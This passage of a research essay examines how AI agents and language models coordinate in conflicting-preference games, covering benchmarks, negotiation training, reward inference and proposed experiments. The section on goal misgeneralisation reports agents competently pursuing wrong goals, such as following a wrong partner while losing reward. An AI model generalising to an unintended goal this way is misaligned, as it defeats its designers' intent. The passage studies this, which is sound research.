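| Llama 3.1 405B | Mostly mismatched | Largely mismatched |

The measure counts only whether the two agents chose the same option, so it can't show whether the pairs that coordinated took turns or one agent always gave way.

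All four models also coordinated more in French than in English, Arabic, Vietnamese or Mandarin, although the payoffs were identical in every language and native speakers had checked the translations. Mistral Large varied most across languages.

The word "selfish" had the largest effect. Agents that received it coordinated far less often and scored much lower. Self-interest doesn't explain this, since giving way earns 7 points and a mismatch earns 0. The selfish agents behaved more like the simulated "aware humans" who always held out for their own favourite and never coordinated. They seem to have acted out a stubborn character even though it lost them points under the scoring in their prompt.

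### Battle of the Colors

*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used ten games to test fifteen models that can read both images and text. One of these, Battle of the Colors, is a visual game similar to the concert game. Two players move towards coloured blocks, and each prefers its own colour. On the benchmark's scale, random play scores 0 and near-ideal play scores 100.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 33.8. OpenAI's o3 came second with 16.7, and twelve of the fifteen models scored 4 or less. A group of 26 students averaged 81.7. These models are older than the current leading ones, so the size of the gap between models and students may be out of date.

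Unwillingness to compromise is only one possible cause of the models' low scores. The models identified between 72% and 91% of the basic elements on the screen correctly, but most predicted less than half of the other player's next moves correctly, compared with 27% for random guessing. Even o3, which predicted 61.5% of the moves correctly, scored only 16.7 when it played. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unusually willing to cooperate, even when cooperation benefited its partner more.

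Xu and colleagues then gave three of the models one of two personas. They told agents with the common-welfare persona to go to the block nearest to both players, whatever its colour. They told agents with the self-interested persona not to cooperate and to go only to blocks of their own colour. The table shows the unscaled scores, where random play scores 0.3. The column headings for the persona results name a different game, but the values fit Battle of the Colors.

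| Model | No persona | Common welfare | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.4 | 14.7 | 0.2 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

With the self-interested persona, every model did about as well as random play. As in the concert game, following the instruction was a poor way to earn points. The instruction also named the action to take, so the experiment shows that the models follow instructions but little about how they weigh a preference against a partner's. Gemini did worse even with the cooperative instruction than with no instruction.

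### Training a model to reach agreement

In these experiments the models only played. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained one on conflicts of values. They used another model to write 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that wants to minimise cost and one that wants to maximise quality. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, in these steps:

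1. The model being trained and a frozen copy of it receive the same dilemma and opposing personas.
2. They exchange proposals for up to seven turns. After each turn, a separate model judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they agree, the trained model writes up the plan, and the judge gives it between 0 and 5 points for "Collective Agency". This objective combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they don't agree, the score is 0.
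4. The pair repeats the dilemma until there are eight conversations. Training makes the model's words more likely if they came from a conversation that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely if it scored below.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Training mostly removed poor conversations, since the lowest score in each group of eight rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest soon came close to the maximum of 5.

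Anantaprayoon and colleagues then used a different judge model to decide whether the trained model resolved 100 new conflicts better than the original did. They made the same comparison with a version trained for Collective Agency by answering questions alone. The systems always took the most likely next word in one column and sampled among likely words in the other.

| Comparison | First model wins, most likely word | First model wins, sampling |
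|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiating, against the original | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Trained by negotiating, against trained alone | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Trained alone, against the original | 39.8% | 41.8% |

The 57.1% is weak evidence of an improvement, because the three evaluation runs had a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. The sampled result is steadier. Training on the same objective without a partner made the model worse at resolving conflicts, so the objective alone doesn't account for the gain. The experiments didn't separate the effect of negotiating from that of practising on dilemmas with opposing personas. The trained model's scores on general tests of mathematics, science and following instructions stayed about the same.

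### Rewarding any deal over none

The personas in this training have no scores of their own. An agent told to minimise cost gets credit for a cheap plan only if the judge counts it towards Collective Agency. The agent can concede everything in the first turn and still get full marks for a well-written plan, but failing to agree always gets the lowest possible score.

Comparing eight conversations makes that difference large. Suppose seven end in agreement and score 4 each, and one fails and scores 0. The method subtracts the average, 3.5, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the failed conversation counts as −2.65 and each successful one as 0.38. Training therefore pushes the model away from the failed conversation seven times as hard as towards any one of the others, whether or not the agent in it had a good reason to refuse.

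Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. In a published example that illustrates this problem, a therapist's client confesses to an old crime for which another person is in prison. One agent has to protect confidentiality and the other has to seek justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and the judge preferred this to the original model's plan for an anonymous disclosure. But if the client refuses, the two aims conflict again, and the part of the plan quoted in the paper doesn't specify which takes priority.

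In an older benchmark, *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2024) had six agents negotiate over a building project with 720 possible deals. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum total score that it should accept. With the best prompt, GPT-4 reached a deal that met the minimums of at least five parties in 81% of games, and of all six in 33%. It rarely proposed a deal below its own minimum, while GPT-3.5 did so in roughly a fifth to a quarter of its proposals. Abdelnabi and colleagues treat these low proposals as arithmetic errors, but counting them would also reveal an agent that agrees too readily.

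### Trade-off or habit?

An agent that weighs its own interest against its partner's can end up with the same deal as one that has learned to agree with everybody. They should behave differently when the situation changes:

| Change | If the agent weighs interests | If it agrees by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way becomes worse than no deal | It stops agreeing | It still agrees |
| The partner never concedes anything | It holds out for more if that could work | It concedes as much as before |
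| The same payoffs appear in a different story | Its choices stay about the same | They follow the tone of the story |
| The partner leaves | It returns to its own favourite | It may stay where it was |

The first change gives the cleanest test. In the concert game with payoffs of 10 and 7, an experimenter could raise both agents' payoff for a mismatch from 0 to 8. Conceding would then earn an agent one point less than refusing, so in a single round an agent that cares only about its own score should stop conceding. Raising the mismatch payoff is better than making the payoff for conceding negative, since a model might avoid negative numbers just because they are negative.

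Buscemi and colleagues varied the payoffs only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they reduced the penalty for mutual cooperation from 5 to 2 and left the other penalties alone, all four models cooperated more on average. A fixed habit of cooperating wouldn't produce that change. However, the result doesn't show whether the models also respond to payoffs when players' tastes conflict, because the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma agree on which cooperative outcome is best. The concert game in the same study used only one set of payoffs.

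The researchers also rewrote the Prisoner's Dilemma as a choice facing the survivors of a plane crash and replaced the numbers with descriptions such as starvation. The models cooperated about as much as before. But when asked, they identified the game in its new form, so the result could reflect either a general inclination to cooperate or what they had learned about how people are supposed to play. Randomly generated payoffs that match no textbook game would make recognition less likely.

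The foraging study comes closest to testing how agents respond to a partner, and its agents barely reacted to their partner's moves. They may have had a habit of moving part of the way towards anyone, or they may have learned where the points were. A scripted partner could distinguish these explanations, for instance by always choosing a location where both agents earn less. An agent following the points should keep its distance from this partner. If an agent did move closer, a final set of rounds played alone would show whether it goes back.

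A corresponding test for training would include dilemmas in which no plan meets both agents' minimum scores. An agent should leave these without a deal, and the reward function would have to give it a higher score for doing so. If a model trained with Anantaprayoon and colleagues' method still reached agreement in 97% of these dilemmas, it would have learned to agree whether or not the deal served its side.

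## Do an agent's learned preferences match what its reward function implies?

An agent that has settled on its partner's favourite concert behaves as if it preferred that concert, although its reward function ranks the other one higher. An observer can look at the agent's choices or at the value estimates inside it, and the ranking found there is the agent's learned preference. Whether it matches the reward function depends on which of three questions the observer asks:

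- Is the agent's policy the best one against its current partner?
- Would the same policy be best if the agent were alone or had a different partner?
- Does the agent's network represent the ranking of outcomes in its reward function?

### One agent, two partners

An agent trains with a partner that always goes to the Bach concert. The agent receives a reward of 3 if they meet at Stravinsky, 2 if they meet at Bach and 0 if they go to different concerts. It is a simple Q-learner that counts only the current round's reward. After each choice, it moves its estimate for that concert a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Both estimates start at 0. The estimate for Bach reaches 1.30 after 10 visits and 1.99 after 50, approaching 2. The estimate for Stravinsky stays at 0 because every visit there gives a reward of 0.

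If the agent now has an accommodating partner, which waits to see where the agent goes and then joins it, the agent still goes to Bach because its estimate for Bach is still higher. It receives the 2 it expected, although Stravinsky would now give it 3. If the agent has stopped exploring, it will never find this out. If it picks a concert at random in 1% of rounds, it visits Stravinsky in 0.5% of all rounds. It needs 11 visits to raise its estimate for Stravinsky above 2, which takes 2,200 rounds on average.

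The agent's policy was therefore the best reply to its original partner, but it is not the best policy with the accommodating one. Its estimates are accurate for a partner who goes to Bach, since the agent then earns a reward of 2 by going to Bach and 0 by going to Stravinsky. But they rank the agent's actions with that particular partner, while its preference for Stravinsky compares meeting there with meeting at Bach.

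The network can't represent that taste. During training the agent never met anyone at Stravinsky, so it never received the reward of 3. An agent whose reward function gave 1 or −5 for that meeting would have gone through exactly the same training, so nobody could tell these agents apart by examining their networks.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. An observer who watches the agent with its original partner can infer only that meeting at Bach gives the agent at least as much reward as going to Stravinsky alone. All the reward functions in this table satisfy that condition.

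| Reward function | Meeting at Bach | Alone at Stravinsky | Meeting at Stravinsky | Alone at Bach | Best choice with an accommodating partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual one | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Stravinsky |
| Prefers Bach | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Bach |
| Wants only company | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Either |
| Wants only Bach | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Bach |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |

The behaviour does rule out a goal penalty, which would have made the agent stay away from Bach.

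The problem in the last row is general. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, note that any equilibrium is compatible with payoffs that are zero everywhere. In a practical example using Pong, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, searched eight simple reward functions for those that best trained a Q-learner to win, to lose and to keep the ball in play. For losing, the search selected a function that gave no reward. Several others did about as well, including one that rewarded the agent when the ball passed its own paddle. The agent with no reward had learned nothing, but an observer might conclude that it wanted to lose.

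In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) show how much the inferred game can differ from the real one. In their example, an observer sees two players always hunt the stag together in a Stag Hunt. The inferred rewards for outcomes that neither player could reach by changing only its own action can then take any value. Some reward functions that fit this behavior make hunting the stag a player's best action whatever the other does, which removes the coordination problem. This ambiguity matters less with a single agent, because all its optimal policies earn the same reward, whereas different equilibria of a game can give different rewards.

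Exploration also makes payoffs harder to infer. Suppose the agent still goes to Stravinsky at random in 1% of rounds. An observer who assumes exact equilibrium play must conclude that both concerts give the agent the same payoff when its partner is at Bach, because otherwise it would never choose the worse one. Without those random choices, the observer would conclude only that Bach's payoff is at least as high as Stravinsky's. Barbara and colleagues prove that if some actions can be arbitrarily rare, no fixed number of observations is enough to recover the set of payoffs that fit the agents' behavior.

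Their remedy is to let the agents fall short of their best reply by a small amount, α. Going to Stravinsky 1% of the time lowers this agent's average reward by 0.02 per round. With α = 0.02, the advantage of a meeting at Bach over going to Stravinsky alone could be anything from about −0.02 to 2. This range includes the true value of 2, but it also includes negative values, which would mean the agent slightly prefers going to Stravinsky alone.

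### What different partners reveal

Many methods assume that agents choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. In a common version, the logarithm of the odds that an agent chooses Bach over Stravinsky equals

η × (expected reward at Bach − expected reward at Stravinsky),

where η measures how sharply the agent responds to differences in reward. With η = 1, an agent with the actual rewards would go to Bach 88% of the time beside a partner that always goes there. An observer who knows η can work back from 88% to a difference of 2, but still learns nothing about meetings at Stravinsky.

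The observer can get the missing equation by pairing the agent with a partner that picks each concert half the time. The agent now expects 1 from Bach and 1.5 from Stravinsky, so it goes to Bach 38% of the time. From the two percentages, the observer can calculate that joining a partner at Bach is worth 2 more than missing the partner, and joining a partner at Stravinsky is worth 3 more.

Even an agent's responses to every partner that chooses with fixed probabilities don't show how much it prefers one meeting place to the other. Suppose another agent gets 12 for a meeting at Bach, 10 for being at Stravinsky while its partner is at Bach, 3 for a meeting at Stravinsky and 0 for being alone at Bach. It still gains 2 by joining a partner at Bach and 3 by joining one at Stravinsky, so it responds to every such partner in the same way, although it likes meetings at Bach far more. The two agents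 can behave differently only with a partner whose choice depends on theirs. With an accommodating partner, the agent with the actual rewards would go to Bach 27% of the time and the other agent almost always.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study an observer that takes part in the game. It commits to a policy, watches how the other agent responds, and tries to find the policy that gives it the best result. They prove that in some games, an observer that watches responses to only one policy can't be confident of getting within a certain distance of its best possible result, however many responses it sees.

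Their alternative lets the observer choose policies that will draw informative responses from the agent. The upper bound on the shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K* after *K* interactions, so halving it takes about four times as many interactions. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. The observer doesn't need to learn all of the agent's preferences, because it only has to predict how the agent will respond to the observer's own policies.

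The method assumes that the agent responds correctly, apart from some noise, to each new policy. The Q-learner in the concert example would instead keep going to Bach when paired with any new partner, until it had relearned its estimates. An observer who took this for a correct response would infer the wrong reward function.

In two-player games where one agent's gain is the other's loss, a single reward function has to account for both agents' behaviour, which makes it easier to infer. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which noisy equilibrium play uniquely determines that function. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also treats as unknown how sharply the agents respond to differences in reward, written η. Doubling every reward and halving η leaves behaviour unchanged, so the method must be given the scale of the rewards in advance. If that scale is wrong,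 the method can still recover how much each feature of an outcome matters relative to the others.

An agent might also go to Bach because it cares about its partner. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models each agent's reward as its own interest plus a weight times the others' interests. In the concert game, an agent might lose 1 by meeting at Bach but add half of its partner's gain of 3, for a total of 0.5. It would then go to Bach, just like the agent that earns 2 there. If a new partner gained only 1, the altruistic agent's total would be −0.5 and it would stay away, while the agent that earns 2 would still go.

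Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees every agent act in two sufficiently different groups can identify the agents' own interests up to a constant. Three agents that play in pairs already form three groups. If the observer confuses an agent's own interest with its concern for others, a policy designed to be altruistic can turn out to be hostile. Their model assumes that agents know each other's interests. Independent learners don't, so they can show such concern only if a designer has included the partner's reward in theirs.

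### Taste, unconditional preference and conditional preference

Köster and colleagues call the ranking in an agent's reward function its taste. They also use two terms from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. An unconditional preference is the one an agent acts on when it is alone or doesn't need to consider others, and it usually matches the agent's taste. A conditional preference depends on what the agent expects others to do.

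The agent in the concert example has a taste for Stravinsky, but it prefers the Bach concert if its partner goes to that one. These preferences don't contradict each other. Köster and colleagues expect conventions to make the two kinds of preference diverge.

An agent's learned preferences can stop matching its reward function when conditions change. Köster and colleagues describe a standard neuroscience test in which an outcome suddenly loses its value. An agent that plans ahead changes its behaviour at once, while a model-free agent must first experience the loss repeatedly. The Q-learner with the accommodating partner has the opposite problem, since its stored values don't include an outcome that has become available.

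Three of their tests in the berry field bear on this gap between reward and behaviour.

Each of four groups of six agents preferred a different colour of berry. Köster and colleagues made one colour brighter by raising the sum of its red, green and blue values from 200 to 450. That colour became the most common one during training, although no agent's reward depended on brightness. They attribute this to image-processing networks adding up their inputs, which gives brighter berries a larger effect. Brightness may only have given the colour an early lead, after which agents had good reason to plant it whatever its appearance. An observer who inferred that the agents liked bright berries could therefore be wrong.

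In another test, the population consisted of 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. Each episode drew 24 players at random from these networks, with repeats allowed, so the mix of preferences varied. In principle, the agents could have learned to settle on whichever colour had the most supporters in each episode, but they did not learn to switch colours between episodes.

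The agents had little to gain from switching colours, which may explain what looks like habit. Another colour had more supporters than red in fewer than one episode in five, and even then the benefit was usually small. With 11 supporters of blue and 8 of red, for example, an all-blue field gives the group only 9% more reward per berry than an all-red one. To benefit, an agent would also have had to work out the mix of players from its small view of the field. Drawing most of the players from one group in each episode would be a stronger test.

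In the third test, every agent's reward function favoured red berries, but each episode started with a field of yellow plants. The agents did not establish red or pursue it strongly, although an all-red field would have doubled everyone's reward per berry and required each agent to recolour only about 29 plants.

The agents may still have been responding correctly to each other, because none of them could gain by replanting alone. Replanting together would also have lowered their rewards at first. Under the cube rule for ripening, a field that is half red and half yellow gives these agents about 19% of the reward of an all-yellow field. For a long time, each step towards red would discourage agents that learn by small changes. Köster and colleagues report this result in a single sentence, without a graph or the number of runs, so its strength is hard to judge.

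### Following a partner into a loss

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in a new situation: capability misgeneralisation, in which it acts incompetently, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a well-known example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

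*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the correct order was sometimes present. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after the partner had left. It received no reward specifically for following the partner, although a separate part of its training taught it to predict the partner's position.

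Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite losing reward, and scored far worse than a policy of random actions. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, so it hadn't lost its ability to navigate. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent.

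The sphere-visiting agent had more information than the Q-learner at Bach. The Q-learner receives the reward of 2 it expects, and nothing indicates that a better one is available. The sphere-visiting agent could observe its latest reward at every step, so it could in principle have detected that its partner was wrong. But its partner had always been right in training, so it had never needed to learn when to stop relying on one.

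Shah and colleagues call a goal "consistent" with an agent's behaviour if the agent performs the corresponding task well. Both "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the correct order" were consistent with the training behaviour, but only "follow the partner" was consistent with the behaviour beside the anti-expert. The definition doesn't require the network to contain either goal, so the experiment shows how the agent behaves with a new partner but not what the network represents.

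The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners. The paper reports no test of this on the sphere task, but more varied training did help in another game, where agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the later, safer part of the game, and it switched to apples.

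### When agents keep track of their partners

An agent must be able to tell its partners apart to respond differently to them. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether agents learn to do this without being trained specifically to do so. Their agents played the cooking game Overcooked using recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, and it was rewarded only for the soup they made together.

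With unfamiliar partners, the agents delivered more soup than agents without memory or agents trained with only one partner. They were also more likely to give each partner the job it was faster at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues then tested whether the agents' networks contained information about their partners. They trained linear probes, simple models that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict each partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they became more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. It was much lower for agents that had trained with equally varied partners but couldn't influence what those partners did.

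This result suggests why an agent might never learn to recognise an accommodating partner. If every partner in training goes to Bach whatever the agent does, information about the partner can't improve the agent's choices. That information would be useful if the agent trained with both insistent and accommodating partners. But the partners in the cooking experiment shared the agent's goal and differed only in ability, so the result may not extend to partners with different tastes.

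A good model of the partner also wouldn't correct a wrong preference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly argues that a better model of the world can help a planning agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively if the agent's estimate of what is rewarding is biased. An agent that had come to value Bach for its own sake could use an accurate partner model to recognise an accommodating partner and lead that partner to Bach.

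### A mistaken preference or a correct response?

If an agent keeps going to its partner's favourite, one interpretation is that training has given it a mistaken preference, because it now passes over an outcome that its reward function ranks higher. The other is that it is responding correctly to the partners it has met, and that it would be wasteful to keep checking whether each new partner might give way.

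Whether the second reading is correct depends on how many of the agent's partners are accommodating. Suppose the agent meets a series of partners for ten rounds each. A fraction *f* of them are accommodating, and the rest always go to Bach. If the agent always goes to Bach, it earns 20 with every partner. It could instead try Stravinsky in the first round and continue only if the partner joins it, which earns 30 with an accommodating partner and 18 with an insistent one. Trying Stravinsky is better when 10*f* is greater than 2(1 − *f*), so when *f* is above 1/6.

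An agent that always goes to Bach is making the best choice if fewer than a sixth of its partners are accommodating, even though it sometimes misses a better outcome. With 100 rounds per partner, the threshold falls to about 2%, so behaviour that is sensible with short-term partners can lose the agent reward with long-term ones.

The sphere-visiting agent fits the same pattern. If all partners are reliable, an agent loses nothing by trusting them completely. Its behaviour suited its training but led to heavy losses when it was paired with the anti-expert. Calling this a mistaken preference makes a claim about what the agent would do in other situations, which its behaviour with the original partner can't support.

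### A test with solo trials, new partners and probes

In the original concert game, an agent earns 0 at either concert when it is alone, so solo trials would reveal nothing. An experimenter could instead pay each agent 1 for going to its favourite alone, and leave the rewards for meetings at 3 and 2. Giving way to an insistent partner is still worthwhile, because it pays 2 instead of 1. The agent would also need to see whether a partner is present and what that partner did in earlier rounds. The test could then run as follows:

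1. Train the agent alone until it reliably goes to Stravinsky, its favourite.
2. Train it beside a partner that always goes to Bach until it reliably goes there too.
3. Stop its learning. Test it alone, with an accommodating partner and with a partner that always goes to Stravinsky.
4. Let it learn again and count how many rounds it takes to change.

The solo training gives the agent some experience of its own preference. Without that experience, the network might contain no preference for a probe to find. For half of the agents, the experimenter should also mix occasional solo rounds into the partner training. If only the agents without these rounds stop choosing Stravinsky when alone, they have probably forgotten their preference through lack of practice.

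The experimenter can read a table-based learner's value estimates directly. With a neural network, it would help to train a second group of agents that prefer Bach, for comparison. Both groups should earn 2 for a meeting at Bach, so that a probe can't distinguish them by the size of that reward. After the partner training, both groups go to Bach, so their behavior doesn't distinguish them either. If a linear probe can still tell from their internal activity which agents prefer Stravinsky, the networks have retained information about that preference. The probe wouldn't show that the agents use this information, so the experimenter has to compare its results with their choices.

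| Choice when alone | Choice with an accommodating partner | Taste found by the probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stravinsky | Stravinsky | Yes | The agent gave way only to its original partner |
| Stravinsky | Bach | Yes | The agent expects every partner to insist |
| Bach | Bach | Yes | The agent acts from habit, although the information survives |
| Bach | Bach | No | The learned preference has moved to Bach |

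An agent that goes to Stravinsky alone but to Bach with an accommodating partner needs one more test, because it may have reasonably expected the partner to insist on Bach. The experimenter can continue its training with a mixture of new partners, like the pool with hidden tastes in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, and have it play ten rounds with each. With the added reward for going to Stravinsky alone, the agent loses only 1 by trying Stravinsky once with a partner who insists on Bach. Trying it is therefore worthwhile if more than 1/11 of partners are accommodating, down from 1/6 without the added reward. If a quarter of them are, an agent that responds correctly should begin to try Stravinsky in the first round. If the agent still goes straight to Bach after long training with this mixture, and has explored enough to have met partners at Stravinsky, it is giving up reward because of a habit.
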